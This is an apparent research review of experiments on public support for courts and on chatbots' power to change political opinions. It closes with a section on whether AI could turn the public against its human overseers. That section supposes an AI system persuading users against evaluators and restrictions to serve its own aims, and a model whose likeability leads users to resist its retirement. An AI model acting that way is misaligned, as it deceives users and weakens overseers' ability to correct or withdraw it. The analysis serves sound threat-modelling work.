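In *Citizens’ Commitment to Judicial Independence*, Engst and Gschwend asked about reforms instead of candidates and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In March 2020, they surveyed 11,352 people in France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person chose six times between two invented reforms of their country's highest court. The reforms differed in what they would do, who proposed them and how strongly the judges objected.

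People most liked a reform that only gave the court more administrative staff. Compared with that reform, they were 3 points less likely to choose one that made judges win a new vote in parliament every three years, and 7 points less likely to choose one that let three-quarters of parliament override a ruling. They were least willing to let the government name half of the judges. They also preferred reforms from a non-partisan committee of legal experts to the same reforms from the government or a party.

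Even people who placed themselves close to the government ideologically, whose side would benefit from a weaker court, preferred extra staff to letting the government name half the judges. They were also less likely to choose a reform when the judges said it "definitely" threatened their independence.

This commitment was weaker in polarized countries such as Hungary and Poland, where government supporters were more willing to let the government choose judges than government supporters in Germany, the Netherlands or Sweden. The judges' warnings had less effect where people trusted the court less. For each additional point of average trust on an 11-point scale, the strongest warning lowered support for a reform by about 2 points more. Engst and Gschwend do not claim that polarization or distrust caused these differences. With only nine countries, a few unusual cases could produce such a pattern,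 and governments that had already captured their courts may have caused both the polarization and the distrust.

In the experiment, the judges always said that the reform threatened or might threaten their independence, even when it only gave them more staff. This may have confused some participants and made the harmless reform look less attractive than it would in real life. Participants also had to choose one of the two reforms, so the results show which one they preferred, not whether they would have opposed either.

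Voters punish leaders only lightly for making judges face regular votes in parliament. This is worrying because judges who need a majority's approval every three years have good reason to please that majority. Engst and Gschwend could not tell whether people missed this danger or thought an elected parliament was entitled to decide. Either way, a government with a parliamentary majority may meet less resistance if it acts through parliament, as PiS did when it gave the Sejm the power to choose members of the judicial council.

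### Why people can oppose a reform and still vote for its author

The European and American results differ less than the studies' conclusions suggest. Two of the European penalties were 3 and 7 points. The American penalties were 4 points in contests between the parties and 6 points in primaries, where both candidates belonged to the respondent's party. In both places, people on average had a modest preference for leaving courts independent.

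The two experiments also differed in what voters had to give up. Europeans could reject a reform and keep their party and all its other policies, while Americans who rejected a candidate in a general election had to accept the other party's candidate. If one American voter's preferences matched the averages, her party's candidate would start 25 points ahead and lose 4 for wanting to curb the Court. He would still be 21 points ahead, so she would not switch over the Court alone. She might switch if she also preferred his opponent on both guns and LGBT rights, which together are worth about 28 points.

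Party loyalty cannot explain everything, however, because the penalty was only slightly larger in primaries, where voters could punish a candidate without helping the other party. Most voters probably cared more about other issues.

Research in Poland supports this explanation. *The Role of Citizens in Democratic Backsliding* describes an experiment in which Poles strongly disapproved of attacks on electoral institutions but did not change their votes in response. A separate analysis found that voters who moved away from PiS after 2015 responded more to the economy and welfare payments than to civic concerns.

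Supporters may also fail to see a reform as an attack. In *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, Mazepus found that Poles saw benign intentions behind changes to checks and balances when their own party proposed them. People also disagree about what democracy requires. In *Democracy I like*, an experiment in Germany and Poland, participants defended the institutions they considered important to democracy. Someone who values elections but thinks of courts as a legal service may therefore feel no duty to protect judges. According to Engst and Gschwend, *Who tolerates democratic backsliding* (2023) found that tolerance of backsliding in Hungary was concentrated in particular groups, including less educated, poorer and more religious people.

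### Threats to ignore the Supreme Court

Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming (2024), in *Executives Strike Back*, tested whether American presidents and governors could gain votes by refusing to obey courts, a more drastic step than backing laws that weaken them. They recruited 810 people online and divided them into three groups. One group read a news article about recent rulings against Democrats, in which President Biden and Democratic governors said they would not respect or enforce rulings that conflicted with "our fundamental rights". Another read a similar article about rulings against Republicans, in which Republican governors and Trump, who was then running for re-election, made similar threats. A control group read about something unrelated.

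Participants then said how much they supported a president ignoring a Supreme Court decision, and how likely they were to vote for a president who had done so. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

| Question | Party | Unrelated article | Own party's leaders threaten | Other party's leaders threaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for ignoring a ruling | Democrats | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
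| Support for ignoring a ruling | Republicans | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Likelihood of voting for the president | Democrats | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Likelihood of voting for the president | Republicans | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

Montgomery and colleagues conclude that partisans reward leaders who ignore the Court. Answers moved in that direction, and those about governors followed much the same pattern. But "reward" is too strong a word for the Republicans. They became less unwilling to vote for a president who ignored the Court, though their average stayed below 4 (more unlikely than likely) even after they had read about their own party's defeats. Democrats ended up slightly more likely than unlikely to vote for such a president.

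Public criticism of the Court was much more acceptable than disobedience. Democrats already supported it, and their support rose from 5.3 to 6.0 after they read about their own party, while Republicans' support rose from 2.9 to 4.3. The articles also raised Democrats' approval of Biden by about half a point, and Republicans who read about their own party's defeats approved less of the Court. A president who criticises the Court may therefore please his own voters, at least for a while.

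Each article reported both lost cases and leaders' angry response, so the experiment has the same weakness as polls taken after the tariff ruling. The defeats alone might have made people more willing to see the Court ignored. The question about voting also left out an opponent and policies, both of which Driscoll and Nelson's conjoint experiment included. The experiment shows how attitudes shift after bad news about one's own party, but it is a poor guide to how many votes a real president would win or lose.

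Evidence from real elections gives the older theory some support. In a study of more than 70 countries, described by Montgomery and colleagues, Jay Krehbiel found that voters were more likely to punish governments for defying courts where respect for the judiciary was already an established norm, which suggests that voters protect courts less in the countries where courts need more protection.

### Leaders' excuses and judges' warnings

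Leaders seldom say that they are weakening a court to gain power. In *Citizens as Democratic Judges*, Van Lit and Meijers argue that earlier research assumed people could tell when a measure harms democracy, but that in practice people hear conflicting claims about it.

Van Lit (2025), in *Beautiful Spark of Democracy*, studied such claims with a factorial experiment, which varies several parts of a text independently. In the summer of 2023, 9,672 people in the Netherlands, France and Germany read an invented news report about Norway. In the report, the prime minister wanted to appoint the members of a new organisation that could dismiss Supreme Court judges or take away public broadcasters' licences. Depending on the version, he gave no reason, said he was fighting corruption, or openly said he wanted more control. In some versions the Supreme Court strongly objected. Participants judged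 whether the plan would make Norway more or less democratic.

Van Lit predicted that the corruption argument would make the plan look more democratic and that the open bid for control would make it look less democratic. He also expected judges to be more convincing when they defended the media than when they defended their own jobs. The second prediction matters for courts because judges who object to court-curbing always have an obvious interest in the outcome.

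Setting the story in Norway removed party loyalty, so the experiment could isolate the effect of the arguments. It also removed a dilemma that voters face at home, because participants could oppose a Norwegian prime minister without giving up a favourite party. The design tests whether people recognise a threat, which is only the first requirement of the backlash theory. *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, by Bor and Mazepus, reports experiments about elections and the media in the United States and Poland that varied both a leader's justification and the party behind the proposal. In the Turkish experiment on court-packing, the government's justifications did not change people's trust in the court.

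Voters can learn from a ruling that a leader has broken the law, but only if they think the judges are independent. Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson studied this in the United States, Germany, Poland and Hungary with scenarios about the COVID-19 pandemic, such as a president approving a vaccine faster than the law allowed. According to Penn State's *Professor's new book examines public perceptions of independent courts*, Americans and Germans tended to side with a court that ruled against the executive. In Poland and Hungary, opinion of the policy was the same whichever way the court ruled, although people there also strongly supported the rule of law. Leaders who capture a court thus remove one of the signals that might have turned voters against them, but they seem to gain little extra approval, since favourable rulings did not make controversial policies much more popular.

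### What people say about obeying court orders

Americans overwhelmingly endorse obedience to courts when pollsters ask about it directly. States United's *Americans Continue to Agree* (2026) reports two national surveys by an organisation that criticises the Trump administration for ignoring judges. In May 2026, about seven in ten adults agreed that Trump should respect rulings that his administration's actions were illegal or unconstitutional, and 52 percent strongly agreed. A June 2025 survey asked about rulings by the Supreme Court in particular:

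| Group | Courts in general, May 2026 | Supreme Court, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | About 90% | 91% |
| Independents | 64% | 69% |
| Republicans | 55% | 68% |

Only 15 percent of Republicans disagreed in May 2026 that the president should obey the Court, down from 23 percent a year earlier. If Republicans made up about two-fifths of each sample, a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Republican approval of the Court did not rise during that year, so people can apparently be unhappy with the justices and still want the president to obey them. But another 30 percent of Republicans neither agreed nor disagreed, and their party's leaders might persuade them either way.

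In Driscoll and Nelson's experiments, only the third of people most committed to the Court clearly punished politicians for supporting plans to limit its powers, and most of that third would not help the other party win. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 70 percent of Americans would vote against a president who defied a court. Defying a ruling might lose a president more votes than supporting such a plan, because it is more blatant. But Montgomery and colleagues found that people became more tolerant of defiance after reading one article about their own party's defeats.

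The poll question also named Trump, so some of the gap between the parties reflects what people think of him. A question about a Democratic president might reverse the gap. In the 2020 election surveys by Bartels and Kramon, nearly everyone wanted the other side's candidate to accept a Supreme Court ruling, but many were less sure that their own should.

The principles voters say they hold can restrain leaders even when they don't decide an election. A committed minority can protest, as Poles did before Duda vetoed two of the court bills in 2017, and as Israelis did in 2023 before Benjamin Netanyahu delayed his plan to overhaul the judiciary. Other politicians also consider public opinion when deciding how to respond to a government's handling of a ruling, as a guest in the Niskanen Center's *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive* points out. A poll showing 70 percent support for obeying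 court rulings might embolden a nervous senator even if few of those people would change their vote over the issue.

Whether voters punish leaders who move against courts depends on both parties remaining committed to the rule of law. Nelson told Penn State that Democrats and Republicans had been equally committed to it until recently, but that preliminary data suggested a split between them. If the split is real and Republicans are now less committed, Trump's own voters, whose support he most needs, would be the least likely to punish him.

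## How far AI systems can change political opinions

The experiments on attacks against courts mostly gave people a few sentences attributed to a politician, whom many of them already distrusted. A chatbot such as ChatGPT belongs to no party and can answer each objection a person raises, with more facts than a politician could fit into a speech. Researchers have tested how well chatbots change political opinions in experiments with more than 100,000 people. One conversation usually changes opinions more than a political advertisement does, and by 2026 AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. However, few people have such conversations outside paid experiments.

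### The largest experiments

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues, from housing to national security, and lasted nine minutes on average.

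The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, left people 11.8 points closer to the position it argued for than the control group. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had an effect of 9.1 points. These are points on an opinion scale, not the share of people who changed sides, so an effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 52 or that a few people completely reversed their opinion.

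Twelve points would be 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale that researchers use to measure support for courts, well above the drop of 0.07 among Democrats around the *Dobbs* ruling. But many participants had probably never thought hard about the policy they discussed, and such opinions may be easier to change than loyalty to an institution.

In the British study, conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the advantage was 52 percent with the larger GPT-4.5. Smaller studies had not found this advantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, compared a chatbot, paid humans and fixed text among 838 Americans and found that all three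 were about equally effective. An experiment of that size could easily miss a three-point advantage, so the British result is better evidence.

### Why the models were persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI models change people's political opinions more when given personal information about them, in some cases including age, gender and party. This information never added more than one point to the change in opinion.

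They also compared eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could had an effect of 8.3 points. When they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, the effect rose to 10.6 points. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction. One recasts the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and the other, "deep canvassing", relies on listening and sharing experiences. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, and models that make more claims may also argue better in other ways.

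Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The final stages of training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in those stages were 3.5 points apart. A small, freely available model also became more persuasive when a second model chose the most promising of at least twelve possible replies at each turn. Its effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's. Groups with little money could therefore build a persuasive system without the safeguards of a commercial chatbot.

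### Persuasion and accuracy

The same researchers used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings they had compared with those of professionals, to check 466,769 of the models' claims. It rated 81 percent of them as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 percent of the claims made with this combination were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

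The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A model that produces many factual claims quickly probably runs out of accurate ones.

True claims are not reliably more persuasive than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models instructed to promote the theory raised belief in it substantially, and models instructed to debunk it lowered belief. People who had talked to a promoting model also trusted AI more afterwards than those who had talked to a debunking one. The increase in belief was much smaller when the researchers told the model to use only accurate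 information, and a later correction reversed it. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

A rule against false claims would still permit a lot of one-sided argument, because accurate claims "can still mislead by omission" (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). For example, a chatbot arguing against the Supreme Court could list every recent ruling in which the justices split by party and leave out the unanimous ones.

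### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion before real elections. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Similar experiments involved about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections.

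The comparison was between people who heard opposite arguments, with no group that had a neutral conversation. The table gives the difference in the share who said they would vote for each candidate, in percentage points:

| Election | Candidate | Difference between hearing the case for the candidate and for the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
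| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These differences combine the effects of two conversations that pushed in opposite directions, so the effect of one conversation is smaller. For example, the share of participants who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the model that supported her. On a separate preference scale from 0 to 100, the same model moved Trump's supporters almost four points toward her, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

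The American effects were probably smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. When Lin and colleagues asked people in Massachusetts about a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects exceeded ten points. Courts fall between the two cases, because most Americans know whether they approve of the Supreme Court but many have no firm view on whether it needs stronger controls.

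Using facts again seemed to make the models more persuasive, though less consistently. When the researchers told the model in Canada to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on the share of people who said they would vote for Poilievre fell from 7.2 to 2.5 points. For Carney and both Polish candidates, avoiding facts made no clear difference to how people said they would vote. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stay truthful.

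### Newer models against advertisements and champion debaters

AI systems have only recently become more persuasive than humans. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared an older version of Anthropic's Claude with a human campaign video on immigration, among 5,198 people. Both changed opinions, with no detectable difference in their effects immediately or five weeks later.

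In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le ran a similar test with newer models and 12,988 people (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). Support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition was 20.3 percentage points higher after a conversation with AI, and 13.5 points higher after a video, than among people who saw nothing political. These figures measure the share of people in favour, so they are not comparable with points on a scale of agreement. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words, so the conversations may have had a larger effect partly because people paid attention for longer.

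Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least. Instructions to use information made OpenAI's models less persuasive, contrary to the British results. In the August experiment, every chatbot argued for the side the researchers gave it, so the developers' safeguards did not prevent political persuasion.

A harder test came in June 2026. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against people with a record of persuading others and paid prizes of up to £1,000 to the best of them. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The effects are in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

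| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still about four points below AI's in the same experiment.

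Speed seems to explain the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead disappeared. Participants who read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

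AI can also change what people do. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which conversations with AI led more people to sign real petitions with their own names.

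### How quickly the effects fade

Several of the researchers questioned participants again later. The last column shows how much of the original effect remained:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, British policy issues | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, United States election | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, British policy issues | Five to ten months | 14% |

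In the 2026 follow-up, most of a year after a single conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining effect suggests that some of the change was genuine, because people who had only pretended to agree in order to please the researchers would be unlikely to keep pretending for months.

Even a temporary change of opinion could decide a vote held the following week, and a temporary drop in support could hurt a court just as it issues a major ruling.

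### No direct test on courts or regulators

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI can change people's trust in courts or regulators. The closest one tried to raise trust in elections. Just before the 2024 election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave 5,432 registered American voters AI-written material that warned about false claims, either as an article or through a chatbot, and questioned 4,385 of them again about a week after the vote. An attack on judges would aim to lower trust, in an institution that most people know less about than elections.

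A simple experiment could test whether chatbots change support for the Court. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that calls judges politicians, one that defends judges, or one that discusses something else, then ask whether they agree with Gibson's three statements about weakening the Court, both immediately and some months later. The effect could be smaller than the effect on policy opinions, because diffuse support is usually stable, or larger, because few people have heard detailed arguments about judicial independence.

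The effect would probably also depend on how credible people find the source, as it did with human critics of the Court. *Just the Facts* (2026) found a similar pattern in combined data from three experiments, with 2,594 participants, in which AI argued against conspiracy theories. The conversations reduced belief by about two points more for each additional point of trust in AI, which was measured on a seven-point scale. The researchers could not assign trust at random, so some other characteristic of people who trust AI may explain the difference.

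### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

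For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject only when this seemed natural, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

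The open conversation changed opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is close to the British results. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed them by only about 1 point out of 100. The share who supported payments of $1,500 a month changed by 21 percentage points after the open conversation, compared with about 1 point (with a margin of error that includes zero) after the hidden persuasion.

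The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Even among people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of an open conversation, so a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

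### The case that the danger is overstated

Campaigns have found it hard to start such conversations too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns experimented with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that in one campaign only 1.7 percent of the voters who received such messages replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If a campaign texted 100,000 voters, that would be about 170 to 340 people. If one in 25 of them switched, the share that The Spokesman-Review gives for the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the campaign would gain 7 to 14 votes.

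Using chatbots to persuade voters might be worth the money. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, persuading one voter costs roughly $48 to $75 by chatbot and about $100 by ordinary methods, but ordinary methods can reach far more people.

Voters do not often start political conversations with AI systems. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in one week of September 2026, 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in ten thousand asked for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics tend to be the most interested in it, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. In real life they also hear the other side's replies, which the experiments left out.

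Warning people that a chatbot may be politically biased can help them resist persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested such warnings in an experiment with 2,144 Americans, before ChatGPT tried to correct their beliefs about economics. The most effective warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent, so most of the effect remained. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short general warning also helped. In earlier research, however, labelling a message as AI-written did not reduce its effect.

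Tadepalli also points to the midterms, in which Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because advertisements are not conversations and many other things affect elections and polling errors. Without relying on one election, Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that it may be harder to turn persuasive ability into real influence than to show it in a study.

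### Groups of AI accounts

One person can use AI to run hundreds of social media accounts that appear to belong to ordinary people. Even without persuasive arguments, these accounts could make hostility to judges look common, so that people who dislike a ruling feel free to reject it. However, the Polish experiment on EU sanctions suggests that information about what others think does not easily change opinions of this kind.

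There is little evidence on whether these networks persuade anyone. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed any minds, but nobody seems to have measured their effect.

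The known campaigns may also be unrepresentative. Investigators find clumsy campaigns more easily than skilful ones, and the campaigns in OpenAI's first report used much older models. A proper test would put AI accounts into a simulated social network and compare its users' opinions with those of people in a network without AI accounts.

### The case that experiments understate the danger

In the hidden persuasion experiment, the chatbot had to wait for a chance to mention basic income. A biased chatbot has a much better opportunity to persuade people when they bring up the subject themselves. Velez and colleagues also tested this, by paying participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly told to give either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version changed opinions by about half as much as the openly persuasive conversation about basic income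 did, and 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, participants played a mayor dividing a city budget and asked a chatbot for feedback. After a few exchanges, both Democrats and Republicans tended to adopt the chatbot's bias.

About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 percent of users search for information with them, according to Pew figures cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Political questions are a small share of chatbot conversations, but the total number of conversations is very large. Such questions would become more common during a dispute that dominates the news, so the figures from September 2026 are a poor guide to what people would ask in the days after a president refused to obey a court.

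Most experiments also used a chatbot that participants had not used before and would not use again. People might place more trust in a familiar assistant that remembers them, and it could return to a subject for years, but there is little evidence so far that this would make it more persuasive. In the eight-week experiment, the effect was somewhat larger among people who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could be due to chance, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing.

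Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This may have put some of them on guard, in which case an assistant they believed to be neutral would have changed their opinions more. Velez and colleagues accept that a determined company could also go further than they did, by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, or by feeding it biased sources. But a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch, because outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and compare its answers.

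## Whether AI could erode public backing for the people who oversee it

The human overseers of AI are the officials, regulators, evaluators and company staff who can inspect, restrict or stop AI systems. Like judges, they sometimes have to refuse powerful people, and anyone they refuse may attack them in public. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such attacks lower public support for the overseers. The case for worrying therefore rests on an analogy with judges, measurements of how persuasive chatbots are, and a few disputes about AI since 2025.

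### Which decisions need public backing

An engineer who shuts down a misbehaving model needs access to the computers, and a regulator who blocks a release needs a law that allows it, but neither needs public support at that moment. Public backing matters more for decisions that need new legislation, take away something people value, or have to stay in force for years.

| Decision | What it depends on first | How the public could obstruct it |
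|---|---|---|
| Shut down a malfunctioning model inside a company | Control of the computers | Hardly at all |
| Withdraw a model that people use every day | The company's control of its service | Users can protest or cancel subscriptions |
| Block a release under an existing law | Legal authority | Voters can elect politicians who promise to repeal the law |
| Give a regulator new powers | A majority in the legislature | Legislators may refuse if their voters object |
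| Keep a restriction in force for years | Funding and political will | Support can fade once the danger leaves the news |

Much of the oversight being discussed in the United States would require new powers. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. He also wanted a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, and government authority to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Congress had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks since he first called for oversight. Many of the overseers he described therefore don't exist yet, so an attacker would only have to keep people from supporting their creation.

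### Three possible attackers

Politicians could use AI to write speeches, run social media accounts or hold conversations with voters about a regulator they dislike. This is the closest case to the attacks on judges, because politicians would still be the ones speaking, for familiar reasons, and only their tools would be new.

AI companies have a financial reason to oppose rules that slow them down, and some of them run chatbots that could present the case against those rules to the public. But the companies disagree with one another, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival campaign networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant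 backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

An AI system could also argue against its overseers without being asked, if training had given it aims that oversight obstructed. It might tell users that the evaluators were incompetent, or that a planned restriction would hurt users. This possibility is the most speculative, because the system would need to have such aims and pursue them without its developer noticing. Attacks on judges are also the poorest guide to this case, since the speaker would be a trusted assistant with no visible stake.

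For any of these attackers to weaken oversight by turning the public against it, four things have to be true:

- Overseers need public backing.
- Messages can lower that backing.
- AI can deliver the messages credibly and to many people.
- The overseers' defenders cannot offset them.

### Do overseers need public backing? The GPT-4o protests

The best evidence that people sometimes side with an AI against those who oversee it comes from OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model, ChatGPT's default since May 2024, with GPT-5 and removed access to it for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

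Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Many users also objected to having no choice, and posts that described the change as forced were more likely to mention users' rights. That complaint could become a problem for the people who oversee AI, because their restrictions deliberately take away choices.

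OpenAI had full legal and physical control of GPT-4o, yet it reversed its first decision to withdraw the model after a protest. This only delayed the withdrawal. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, and it did not reverse that decision, although the protest was larger. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the retirement.

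OpenAI (2026) said that it had improved the personality of newer models and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share may understate demand, since the company had restored the model for paying customers. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent would be hundreds of thousands of people. Far fewer campaigned in public. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, an average of ten posts each, and those Lai studied came from 381. A small, committed group can evidently make a protest look like a mass movement, at least for a few days.

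These protests were about a product, and OpenAI had not presented the withdrawal as an emergency safety measure. A closer parallel to oversight came in September 2025, when the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch users to a model they had not picked during conversations on sensitive or emotional topics. About 8 percent of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about interventions like this, including safety mechanisms and limits on the model's behaviour. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 29 percent appealed to users' rights or questioned whether the company's decisions were legitimate. Wu used a smaller OpenAI model to sort the posts, so the percentages are approximate.

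Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that once people grow attached to a model, companies and regulators have less time to change it. He found expressions of attachment in 78 percent of Japanese posts and 38 percent of English ones. But he examined only 150 posts from the first 48 hours and did not ask anyone about regulation. OpenAI successfully retired the model six months later, which also counts against his conclusion.

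*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Training by its developer to be likeable could therefore protect a model against its overseers, even if the model never planned this.

The campaign's demands have also changed. In October 2026, a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, 2026). If a company did this with a dangerous model, anyone with suitable computers could run a copy, and no overseer could withdraw it. Users also complained in November when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-5.6, though mainly because they thought its replacement was worse (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

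Public backing may well matter less than the protests suggest. Large majorities of Americans already want AI companies to meet safety standards, yet Congress has not passed a law. If strong support does not produce oversight, a modest loss of support may not prevent it. Similarly, research on courts finds that most voters who dislike an attack on judicial power still vote for their usual party. Backing probably matters most in close legislative votes and for products with devoted users, and least in an emergency inside a company.

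### How overseers differ from judges

The public knows little about judges and probably even less about AI overseers. Few people could name an AI evaluator, and most have never seen one at work.

AI overseers also lack the robes and courthouses that, according to positivity theory, sustain support for judges. The Supreme Court has issued rulings for more than two centuries, and Democrats' loyalty to it eroded only after years of defeats. A new regulator would start without such goodwill, so its first unpopular decision could do more damage to its public support.

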